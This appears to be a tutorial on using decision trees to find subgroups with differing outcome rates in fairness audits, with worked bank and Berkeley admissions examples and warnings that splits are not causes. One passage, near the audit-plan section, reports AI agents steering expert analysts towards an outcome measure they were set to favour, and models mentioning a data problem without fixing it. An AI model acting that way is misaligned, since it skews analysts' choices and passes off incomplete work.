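# Finding subgroups with different outcome rates using decision trees, and why the splits are not causes

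## Subgroups, outcome rates and decision trees

A decision tree is a statistical model that divides people into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about their recorded characteristics. Analysts in medicine, social research and algorithm auditing use these trees to find groups with unusually high or low rates of an event, such as an illness, an arrest, a loan refusal or a wrong prediction by a computer model. Each group has a plain description, such as "renters who started their job less than two years ago". These clear descriptions are much of the method's appeal, but readers easily mistake them for explanations.

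Take an invented bank that received 1,000 loan applications and refused 200 of them. A tree grown on its records might look like this:

```
All applicants: 1,000 people, 200 refusals (20%)
|
|-- Two years or more in current job: 600 people, 60 refusals (10%)
|
|-- Under two years in current job: 400 people, 140 refusals (35%)
    |
    |-- Owns home: 200 people, 40 refusals (20%)
    |
    |-- Rents home: 200 people, 100 refusals (50%)
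```

A reader starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches. The bank refused 20% of all applicants. The tree first splits them by whether they had held their current job for at least two years. The bank refused 10% of the 600 people who had, and the tree does not divide this group further. It splits those who had held their job for less than two years into owners and renters. The bank refused 20% of these owners and 50% of these renters. Every applicant ends up in exactly one of the three final groups.

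Each question in the tree is a *split*, which consists of a variable and either a cut-point (two years in the job) or a set of categories (renting). A final group is a *leaf*, and the answers that lead to it are its description. A *subgroup* is any part of the population that an analyst can describe by its members' characteristics, so every leaf is a subgroup, but most subgroups are not leaves. Each percentage is an *outcome rate*, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs.

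A *disparity* is a difference between groups in an outcome rate or in a model's error rate. The disparity in refusal rates between renters new to their jobs and applicants with longer service is 40 percentage points. Calling a difference a disparity implies nothing about its cause or whether it is fair. An *audit* is a systematic check of a decision process or model for disparities. Auditors usually care most about *protected attributes*, which are characteristics such as race or sex that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The invented tree contains no protected attributes.

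Trees grown on real data look much the same. *Quit Now?*, a study of an online programme for people giving up smoking, reports a tree grown on data from 824 participants, 19.8% of whom were abstinent at three months. The first split was on the number of logins. Of the 656 people who logged in fewer than 13 times, 13.7% were abstinent, compared with 43.5% of the 168 who logged in 13 or more times.

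A person's *outcome propensity* is the probability of the outcome given that person's recorded characteristics, written P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and X stands for the characteristics. A leaf's outcome rate estimates the average outcome propensity of the people in it. Outcome propensity differs from the "propensity score", which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) defined in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* as the probability of receiving a particular treatment, given the observed characteristics. If some loan applicants had attended a budgeting course, an applicant's propensity score would be the chance of having attended, and the applicant's outcome propensity would be the chance of refusal. Outcome propensity is more similar to the disease risk score, which *Use of Machine Learning to Compare Disease Risk Scores and Propensity Scores*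 traces to work by Miettinen in 1976. The disease risk score is the probability of the outcome for a person who goes untreated.

### Why analysts search for groups

The bank's overall refusal rate of 20% does not show that one group was refused at a rate of 50%, and breaking the figure down by one characteristic at a time may not reveal it either. Suppose that half of the 600 applicants with longer service rent, and that the bank refused 10% of both the renters and the owners among them. Then its refusal rate is 26% for all renters and 14% for all owners. It is 35% for applicants with shorter service and 10% for those with longer service. Neither comparison shows a rate near 50%, because that rate applies only to renters with shorter service.

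New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires hiring software audits that compare "selection rates", which are a type of outcome rate. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women who apply get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. In the sample audit in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), men and women have almost equal rates, 48% and 47%. When applicants are grouped by both sex and ethnicity, the rates range from 52.2% for white men to 41.2% for Native American women. Dividing applicants into smaller groups reveals more differences but makes each rate less certain. The rate for Native American women is based on 7 selections among 17 applicants, so one more selection would have raised it to 47%.

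Listing every combination is impractical because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. For each yes-or-no characteristic, a group's description can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it. Ten characteristics therefore give 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible descriptions, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Most of these groups would be tiny or empty.

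In *Sources of inequality in “living well” with dementia*, Clare, Gamble and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with data on 1,537 people in Britain. Crossing 12 characteristics, including age, income and home ownership, gave 153,600 cells, of which only 418 contained anyone, so they grew small trees instead. Quality of life was a score from 13 to 52, so each leaf had a mean instead of a rate. One tree for this outcome had six leaves of between 53 and 470 people. The lowest mean was 31.2, for people under 65 who did not own their home outright, and the highest was 39.0, for outright owners with higher incomes who often used the internet. Although these means differed clearly, the tree accounted for only about 4% of the variation between individuals, so knowing which leaf a person was in reveals little about their own score.

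Without an automated search, analysts tend to examine the groups they already suspect. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three data scientists experienced in subgroup analysis, and all three relied mainly on prior or outside knowledge. One of them, facing thousands of diagnosis codes in a study of disparities in medical records, had kept the codes for which the literature already reported disparities. That choice is defensible, but it cannot reveal a disparity that nobody has reported. A tree widens the search with little computation because the algorithm compares only the possible next questions at each step, not every combination of questions. For the same reason, it can miss a group that can be reached only through a first question that looks unpromising.

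### Tables, regressions and trees

The simplest alternative is a table of groups that an auditor chooses before looking at the outcomes. DCWP's sample audit has 2 sex categories, 7 race or ethnicity categories and 14 combinations. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, also starts with predefined groups based on sensitive attributes. It specifies in advance which gap in error rates to test, and it flags groups that are too small instead of testing them.

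If the groups are fixed first, nobody can pick one because its rate looked alarming, and regulators can compare one year or one employer with another. But they will miss any group that is not on the list. DCWP's tables do not include age, for example, so an audit limited to their categories would miss a hiring tool that rejected older women at twice the usual rate. A tree can find a group that nobody named, but the same records are then used both to choose the group and to measure it, which tends to exaggerate how unusual the group is. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which presents a tree method for finding patients for whom clinical risk models perform poorly, treats the figures in its final groups as exploratory.

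Regression, the standard tool of social and medical statistics, in its simplest form treats the outcome as a sum of separate contributions, one for each characteristic. Fitted by least squares to the invented bank's records, such a model adds 25 percentage points for being new to the job and 12 for renting. It predicts refusal rates of 41% for renters new to their jobs and 29% for owners new to theirs, but the true rates are 50% and 20%. An *interaction term* can correct this by adding a contribution that applies only when two characteristics occur together. With a term for "new to the job and renting", the model reproduces all the rates exactly, but the analyst has to think of including it.

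Including every possible interaction is rarely practical. In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) compared methods on simulated populations of 192 groups with known outcome rates. With 2,000 people, categorical characteristics and an outcome that affected about 15% of them, the regression containing all interactions reached a solution in only 16.7% of runs. A plain table of rates for the 192 groups also did badly in small samples, since even 5,000 people leave an average of 26 per group. The regression without interactions could not represent the true pattern of rates, but at these sample sizes it still did better than most of the other methods because its errors varied less. The one method that did about as well was a multilevel regression, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards what the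 separate characteristics would predict.

Conditional inference trees, which choose each splitting variable by a statistical test, did moderately well in small samples and well in large ones. CART, the classic algorithm, rarely split the data, so in many runs it assigned all 192 groups the same rate. An auditor whose CART tree has no splits has therefore not shown that the groups' rates are equal.

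How well a decision tree predicts depends on how the outcome varies across the population. Venkatasubramaniam, Wolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Decision trees in epidemiological research*, simulated samples of 250 people. When the population consisted of a few distinct groups, the trees' average squared prediction error was between 1.2 and 1.3, against 2.04 for a linear regression. When the outcome rose gradually with several characteristics, the regression's error was 1.03 and the trees' was above 4, because a tree predicts a single value for each group and can only approximate a gradual change in steps. It is sensible to use a tree to propose groups and then measure those groups by other means, preferably in other data.

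Trees were invented to deal with interactions. Morgan and Sonquist (1963), in *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal*, thought that survey analysts had handled most problems reasonably well, except for interaction effects. They proposed Automatic Interaction Detection, a procedure that repeatedly splits a sample in two. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, recounts that statisticians at first took little interest. Einhorn showed in 1972 that the procedure could severely overfit, finding patterns in noise. A year later, Doyle pointed out that when two variables are highly correlated, one can keep the other out of the tree. Interest revived with CART, which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. CART grows a large tree and then prunes it to the size that predicts best on data held back from the fitting. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis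 added the conditional inference tree in 2006. Epidemiologists adopted trees to find high-risk groups, and health inequality researchers applied them to combinations of social positions, though *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a 2021 review, warned of arbitrary splits that might not recur in other data. Algorithm auditors now build their own versions. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted a method from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to find subgroups in which a machine-learning model performs differently.

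### Four questions about one tree

People use a tree like the bank's to try to answer four different questions: which groups have a high refusal rate, which groups will have one in the future, what would change the rate, and whether anyone intended it.

The counts show that, among the 1,000 applicants on file, people who are new to their jobs and rent have a high rate. Expecting the same pattern among next year's applicants is a prediction. The tree can be used to make that prediction if its rates also hold for applicants whose records were not used to grow it, and as long as the bank and its customers stay roughly the same.

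Finding what would change an outcome rate is a different task from finding subgroups whose rates differ. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) separates description and prediction from what it calls counterfactual prediction, which concerns how things would have gone had the world been different. In its example, a previous hospital stay may help predict which patients with heart failure will die, but nobody would propose closing hospitals to save lives. The split on logins in the smoking study could be misread as causal in the same way. Logging in may help people quit, but it may also be that determined people log in more, or that people who have gone back to smoking stop visiting the site. Any of these explanations could produce the same rates of 13.7% and 43.5%.

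More data of the same kind would not show whether a split is a cause. Loan officers at one bank might follow a written rule that counts renting against anyone new to a job. Officers at another might never learn who rents and look instead at savings, which tend to be low among applicants who rent and are new to their jobs. Both banks could produce identical records of job, housing and refusal, and so identical trees, yet recording a renter as an owner would change the decision only at the bank with the written rule. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, class description, prediction, causal inference and decision as mathematically distinct tasks. They prove that if two states of the world generate the same distribution of data but give different answers to a question, no method can converge on the right answer in both, whatever the sample size or computing power. The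 analyst needs something from outside the table, such as an experiment, a copy of the bank's rules, or an assumption that can be defended on other grounds. Adjusting for known confounders (variables that influence both a supposed cause and the outcome) does not account for unmeasured ones, and Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues advise readers to treat the conclusions from their own trees as exploratory.

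Knowing what caused a disparity does not establish intent. Whoever wrote the rule about renters may have wanted to reduce defaults, or to keep out an ethnic group whose members mostly rent. Each applicant gets the same decision either way, so the tree is the same too. Evidence about the purpose would have to come from sources such as minutes, messages and the alternatives the bank turned down. There can also be intent without a disparity, since an official who tried to exclude a group and failed might leave refusal rates equal.

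## Choosing the outcome, the population and the variables

Before growing a tree, an analyst chooses the outcome to measure, the people to include and the characteristics the tree can split on. Two analysts using the same bank's records can choose differently, and the outcome rates in their leaves will then measure different things even if the trees look alike.

### What the outcome measures

An auditor of the invented bank could measure at least four outcomes:

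| Outcome | People counted | Meaning of a high value in a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: the bank refused the loan | All applicants | The bank refused many of these applicants |
| Recorded event: the borrower defaulted | Borrowers | Many of these borrowers failed to repay |
| Error: the bank's risk model flagged someone who went on to repay | Borrowers who repaid | The model was often wrong about reliable borrowers |
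| Gap: predicted risk minus actual default | Borrowers | The model overstated these borrowers' risk on average |

The decision is the easiest outcome to measure because the bank recorded one for every applicant. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets aside gaps in acceptance rates because an analyst can estimate them directly, without knowing who would have repaid. But an analyst can't tell from a leaf's high refusal rate whether the refusals were mistakes.

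Whether an event is recorded depends partly on who was watching. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, they may make more arrests there even if residents of both offend equally often. A decision tree with arrest as its outcome finds the groups that police arrest often, which may not be the groups that offend most.

Calculating an error or a gap requires both a prediction and the actual outcome. The gap is a person's predicted risk minus their outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). If the model gave 100 borrowers a 20% risk and 20 of them defaulted, the gap is +0.2 for each of the 80 who repaid and −0.8 for each of the 20 who defaulted, so the average gap is zero. Choosing a different kind of error also changes which groups a tree finds.

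### When one outcome stands in for another

The outcome a model learns to predict is its *label*. Often the quantity that matters is not in the data, so developers choose a label that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. Its programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs.

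Black and white patients with the same algorithm score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Costs were similar despite the difference in illness because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers linked to poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons, but their data do not separate these.

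They then trained three new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Neither the original algorithm nor the new models used race as an input.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the disparity, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined cost and health reduced this excess to 7,758. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company responded to the study by saying that its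 cost model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not address the criticism that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, returned to the case using synthetic records that the original team had released. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped similar patients using a random forest, a model that combines many trees. The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the actual 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest third and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in four healthier groups. A model trained on the number of conditions had no detectable error in any group. The patients are synthetic, but the figures illustrate how an average can hide opposite errors. Finding these errors required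 a better measure of need than cost, because comparing predicted cost with actual cost could not reveal that cost was a poor measure.

The same problem can arise wherever the real target is vague. An employer looking for "good" employees might use punctuality as the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that this label would put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage if they are poorer on average and live further from work, even if they outperform colleagues in other ways.

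Sometimes the available data limit the choice of outcome. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used bank-account ownership instead of loan default in their East African data, partly because they knew of no public African dataset that covered both default and protected attributes. They argue that the trade-offs between accuracy, interpretability and fairness have the same structure for both outcomes. Even if so, the groups with high rates may differ between the two outcomes, since someone without a bank account may still repay loans reliably.

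### Who is in the data

A refusal rate calculated over everyone who applied still leaves out people whom branch staff talked out of applying. The analyst also has to decide whether to count people or records. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patient-years, so a patient with three years of data counted three times. Their 49,618 patients contributed about 100,000 patient-years.

A more serious limitation of default rates is that the bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives examples from bail, where courts observe missed hearings only among defendants they release, and from child protection, where some outcomes are visible only in cases that staff open for investigation.

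Selective labels can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose a bank lends to every salaried applicant but examines the accounts of self-employed applicants and lends only to the 400 with the strongest finances. The last column below shows what would have happened if the bank had lent to everyone, which the bank cannot observe.

| Group | Applicants | Loans granted | Defaults among loans granted | Defaults if every applicant had a loan |
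|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 200 (20%) |

A tree grown on the bank's loans would put salaried borrowers in the higher-risk leaf, but among all applicants, the self-employed are twice as likely to default. The bank cannot detect this reversal from its records. They are consistent with any default rate for all self-employed applicants from 2%, if none of the 600 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 62%, if all of them would have.

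Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in medicine. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then need a stent or bypass. Each model's score was how often it ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death or a serious heart event within 30 days, so the patients they ranked higher tended to be at lower risk.

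The proposed explanation is that doctors rarely catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model given only the ECG can learn to associate a normal one with higher risk. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different outcome measures. But models trained to recognise heart attacks scored about 0.7 among the same untested patients on the same measure, so the change of measure alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

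Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with a method called *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version in which a model fitted to approved applicants estimates the default risk of refused ones. This works if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky. It would fail for the self-employed applicants in the table above if the bank had not recorded what it saw in their accounts, because the model would give the 600 refused applicants the 5% risk of the 400 approved ones.

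Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a lenient loan officer might have approved someone whom a strict one refused. If applicants reach officers more or less at random, the lenient officer's loans provide some evidence about the people the strict one turned away, but none about applicants whom every officer would refuse. An auditor who can use neither method should measure refusals, or state that the default rates apply only to borrowers.

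### Protected attributes in the tree

An auditor can offer sex to the tree as a possible split or withhold it. Suppose another invented bank has these records:

| Applicants | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Women working part-time | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Women working full-time | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Men working part-time | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Men working full-time | 400 | 40 (10%) |

The best single split depends on whether sex is available:

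```
Sex offered
All applicants: 1,000 people, 200 refusals (20%)
|-- Women: 500 people, 150 refusals (30%)
|-- Men: 500 people, 50 refusals (10%)

Sex withheld
All applicants: 1,000 people, 200 refusals (20%)
|-- Part-time: 400 people, 100 refusals (25%)
|-- Full-time: 600 people, 100 refusals (17%)
```

Both trees describe the records correctly. In the second, part-time work acts as a proxy for sex. Part-time applicants have a higher refusal rate only because three-quarters of them are women. Someone who read only that tree would see a gap of 8 percentage points between working patterns and miss a gap of 20 points between women and men.

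A tree may not split on sex even when sex is one of the variables it can use. Suppose instead that the bank refused 35% of part-time applicants and 10% of full-time applicants, regardless of sex, and that this meant refusing 25% of women and 15% of men. The tree would split on working hours and stop. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show more generally that if people with the same other characteristics have the same outcome rate whatever their group, knowing the group does not improve the best possible prediction. A small tree rarely makes the best possible prediction, though, so it may still split on sex because sex summarises several other variables in one question.

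Keeping protected attributes in the file is therefore sensible even when the tree is not allowed to split on them, because the analyst can then compare groups within each leaf. In the tree without sex, this would reveal refusal rates of 30% for women and 10% for men in both leaves. Modenesi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by race. The patients whose illness the score most underestimated included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones, so Black patients were overrepresented where the score did badly for everyone. Within that group, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. A comparison of overall averages would have combined these two disparities into one figure.

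Many lenders do not record race, so auditors estimate it from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with that surname belong to group A, and members of A are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's area. The odds of belonging to A rise from 40:60 to 120:60, or a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and area are unrelated.

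Errors in these estimates change the disparity that an auditor measures. Suppose two groups of equal size have refusal rates of 30% and 20%, and a method classifies 80% of each group correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to refusal, the estimated groups have rates of 28% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Mistakes that are related to refusal can widen the gap. For example, the method may wrongly assign residents of a poor area to group A. If the bank refuses poor applicants more often, these people raise the apparent rate for A, and a tree that splits on estimated race may be separating applicants mostly by address.

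### Variables recorded after the decision

An auditor should usually leave out anything recorded after the decision. For example, only approved applicants have an interest rate on file. If the tree could split on whether an applicant has one, it would produce two leaves with refusal rates of 0% and 100%, and stop, which would be perfectly accurate but useless for finding groups. Other cases are harder to spot. In the smoking study, nobody could know on the first day how many times a participant would log in, so the number of logins could not be used then to identify who would need more help. Modenesi and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping patients using only records from the year before the outcome.

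The bank's own risk score comes before the decision, but splitting on it causes a similar problem. A leaf defined as "score below 600" may have a very high refusal rate, but that doesn't tell an auditor who these applicants are. An auditor can see more clearly where in the process a disparity arises by growing a separate tree for each stage, one with a low score as the outcome and another with refusal as the outcome.

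### The written audit plan

Each of these choices can alter the result, so an auditor should record them before looking at any outcome rates. Otherwise it is easy to keep changing the outcome or the variables until a striking leaf appears, or until an awkward one disappears. A plan also makes an uneventful result easier to interpret. *KAISEN* points out that a clean audit can mean that no disparity exists, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the printed output looks identical in every case. A plan for the first invented bank might read:

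| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which applicants does the bank refuse most often? |
| Outcome | Refusal at the first decision; not a measure of whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Population | Everyone who applied in 2025, one record per person; the number who withdrew, reported separately |
| Variables | Facts on the application form at the time of the decision; no bank scores or later correspondence |
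| Protected attributes | Sex and age withheld from the first tree and compared within its leaves, then offered to a second tree; race neither recorded nor estimated |
| Smallest group | 100 people |
| Smallest gap worth reporting | 10 percentage points |
| Use of the records | One half to grow the trees, the other half to measure the leaves |
| Later changes | Listed with reasons, and their results labelled exploratory |

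The minimum group size depends on the smallest gap the auditor cares about. A rate of 20% measured in 100 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so an auditor who cares about gaps of 5 points needs larger groups. Modenesi and colleagues fixed their minimum group sizes in advance and reported smaller groups as untested instead of merging them until a test was possible. In a second audit, of a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, they added one analysis after seeing the results for that sample and labelled it exploratory.

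Written plans matter more now that analysts delegate this work to AI models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. In their own experiments, they asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code to predict risk from records in which past decisions had changed the outcomes, for instance because families reported to a child-protection hotline had received help. Without guidance, the five newest models accounted for this effect in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In more than half of the child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code. When given a short description of how decisions affected outcomes, the newest models got it right almost every time. When the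 instructions stated the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses across all the models were correct.

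## Growing the tree: a worked example

With the audit plan settled, the analyst can grow the tree. CART, the most widely used algorithm, is simple enough to carry out by hand on a small table:

1. Put everyone in one group.
2. List every way to split the group in two. A numerical variable can be cut between any two neighbouring values. A variable with unordered categories, such as region, can be divided into any two sets of categories.
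3. Calculate the gain of each candidate split, which measures how much it separates people with different outcomes.
4. Make the split with the largest gain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each new group until a stopping rule applies.
6. Prune the tree by removing branches that add too little.

Computer scientists call this procedure *greedy* because each step chooses the split with the largest immediate gain, regardless of which splits it leads to later. *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026) is a free package for the statistical software R that implements most of the methods in the 1984 book on CART.

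### The gain of a split

*Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2022) defines the gain of a split as the amount by which it reduces the sum of squared prediction errors, where each person's prediction is their group's average.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is the outcome rate. Take a group of n people with rate p, and count the outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The np people with the outcome each have a squared error of (1 − p)², and the n(1 − p) people without it each have p². These add up to np(1 − p). If a split creates groups of n₁ and n₂ people with rates p₁ and p₂, then:

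```
Gain = np(1 − p) − n₁p₁(1 − p₁) − n₂p₂(1 − p₂)
     = n₁p₁² + n₂p₂² − np²
     = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The second line follows because the two groups together contain the same number of outcomes as before, so np = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂. Replacing p with (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂) gives the third line.

The gain therefore depends on the gap between the two rates and on how evenly the split divides people. Doubling the gap quadruples the gain. For a given gap, the gain is largest when the groups are equal in size and small when one of them is tiny.

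This explains the order of the splits in the first invented bank's tree. Splitting the 1,000 applicants by time in the job gives groups of 600 and 400 with refusal rates of 10% and 35%, for a gain of 240 × 0.25² = 15. Splitting them by housing gives two groups of 500 with rates of 14% and 26%, for a gain of 250 × 0.12² = 3.6. The tree therefore splits by time in the job first. Among the 400 applicants new to their jobs, splitting by housing then gives a gain of 100 × 0.3² = 9.

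Many descriptions of CART use *Gini impurity* instead. This is the probability, 2p(1 − p), that two people drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different outcomes. The fall in average Gini impurity after a split is the gain multiplied by 2/n. Since n is the same for every candidate split of a group, the candidates rank in the same order under both measures.

### The Berkeley admissions counts

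In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of the men who applied to its graduate programmes than of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the figures for the whole campus in *Science* in 1975. Textbooks usually use a smaller table that covers the six largest departments, which the data identify only by letter. These departments received over a third of all applications, according to the textbook extract in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* The origin of the smaller table is unclear: *UCB_applicants*, which documents a version of the dataset, notes that the 1975 article does not give these counts explicitly. The University of Toronto's *The Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* lists them in full:

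| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | 64.4% |
| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | 63.2% |
| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | 35.1% |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | 34.0% |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | 25.2% |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | 6.4% |
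| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | 38.8% |

The outcome here is admission, so a high rate is good for the applicant. There are two variables to split on, sex and department. Sex allows only one split. Six departments can be divided into two sets in 31 ways, but there is no need to try them all. With a yes-or-no outcome, the best division always falls somewhere along the list of categories sorted by outcome rate. Efficient methods of this kind are well established for Gini impurity, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Split Categorical Feature with Mean Absolute Error Criteria in CART*, note. The departments' letters happen to run from the highest rate to the lowest, which leaves five divisions to compare:

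| Candidate first split | Admission rates | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 44.5% / 30.4% | 21.9 |
| A / B to F | 64.4% / 32.1% | 77.3 |
| A and B / C to F | 64.0% / 26.1% | 144.9 |
| A to C / D to F | 53.1% / 22.1% | 107.9 |
| A to D / E and F | 48.4% / 14.9% | 104.0 |
| A to E / F | 44.8% / 6.4% | 88.6 |

For sex, the gain is 2,691 × 1,835 / 4,526 × (0.4452 − 0.3035)², or about 21.9. Separating departments A and B from the rest has a gain of 144.9, more than six times as much, so the tree starts with that split. Separating F from the rest produces a slightly wider gap (38.4 percentage points against 37.9), but its gain is much lower because F received only 714 of the 4,526 applications.

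CART then treats each new group as if it were a separate dataset. Departments A and B admitted nearly equal shares of their applicants, so separating them has a gain of only 0.05. Splitting their applicants by sex has a gain of 3.6. Among applicants to departments C to F, the result is the opposite: separating F gains 36.0, while sex gains only 0.07, since these departments together admitted 26.5% of women and 25.5% of men. If the analyst allows no more than two splits between the top of the tree and any leaf, the result is:

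```
All applicants: 4,526 people, 1,755 admitted (38.8%)
|
|-- Departments A and B: 1,518 people, 971 admitted (64.0%)
|   |
|   |-- Women: 133 people, 106 admitted (79.7%)
|   |
|   |-- Men: 1,385 people, 865 admitted (62.5%)
|
|-- Departments C to F: 3,008 people, 784 admitted (26.1%)
    |
    |-- Departments C, D and E: 2,294 people, 738 admitted (32.2%)
    |
    |-- Department F: 714 people, 46 admitted (6.4%)
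```

Women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall, but at a higher rate in the only part of the tree that splits on sex. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* attributes the overall gap to women applying more often to departments with higher rejection rates. Only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, compared with 51% of the men. The tree cannot show whether anyone discriminated.

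An analyst may want to remove the influence of a known characteristic before looking for groups. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues describe fitting a regression on that characteristic, subtracting its predictions from the outcomes, and growing the tree on the differences, called residuals. For Berkeley, this means subtracting each department's admission rate from its applicants' outcomes. The average residual is then 1.4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the gain from splitting all applicants by sex falls from 21.9 to 0.2. This small overall difference masks the 17-point gap in departments A and B, so adjusting for a variable can hide a group that an auditor would want to see.

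### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, CART would keep splitting until no split had any gain. For the Berkeley data, that would mean 12 leaves, one for each combination of sex and department. With more variables, many leaves would contain only one person, so their outcome rates would be 0% or 100%.

The simplest rule is a minimum leaf size. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues required at least 20 people in a group before splitting it and at least 7 in each leaf, which suits a small exploratory study. The bank's audit plan sets a minimum of 100, which would allow the Berkeley tree's leaf of 133 women but not a separate leaf for the 25 women who applied to department B.

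Another rule stops splitting a group when the best available split has too small a gain. But a weak split sometimes makes a strong one possible further down, so CART grows a large tree first and then removes weak branches, a step called *cost-complexity pruning*. The analyst sets a penalty, λ, for each extra leaf. Working up from the bottom of the tree, the algorithm divides the total gain from each branch's splits by the number of leaves the branch adds. If the result is below λ, the algorithm replaces the branch with a single leaf.

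For the Berkeley data, with no limit on depth, pruning the full tree gives:

| Price per extra leaf (λ) | Leaves | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.6 | 5 | Women in A and B; men in A and B; C and D; E; F |
| 3.6 to 3.8 | 4 | A and B; C and D; E; F |
| 3.8 to 36.0 | 3 | A and B; C to E; F |
| 36.0 to 144.9 | 2 | A and B; C to F |
| Over 144.9 | 1 | Everyone |

The five-leaf tree separates department E from C and D, a split that did not fit in the two-level tree. This split has a gain of 3.8, slightly more than the split on sex.

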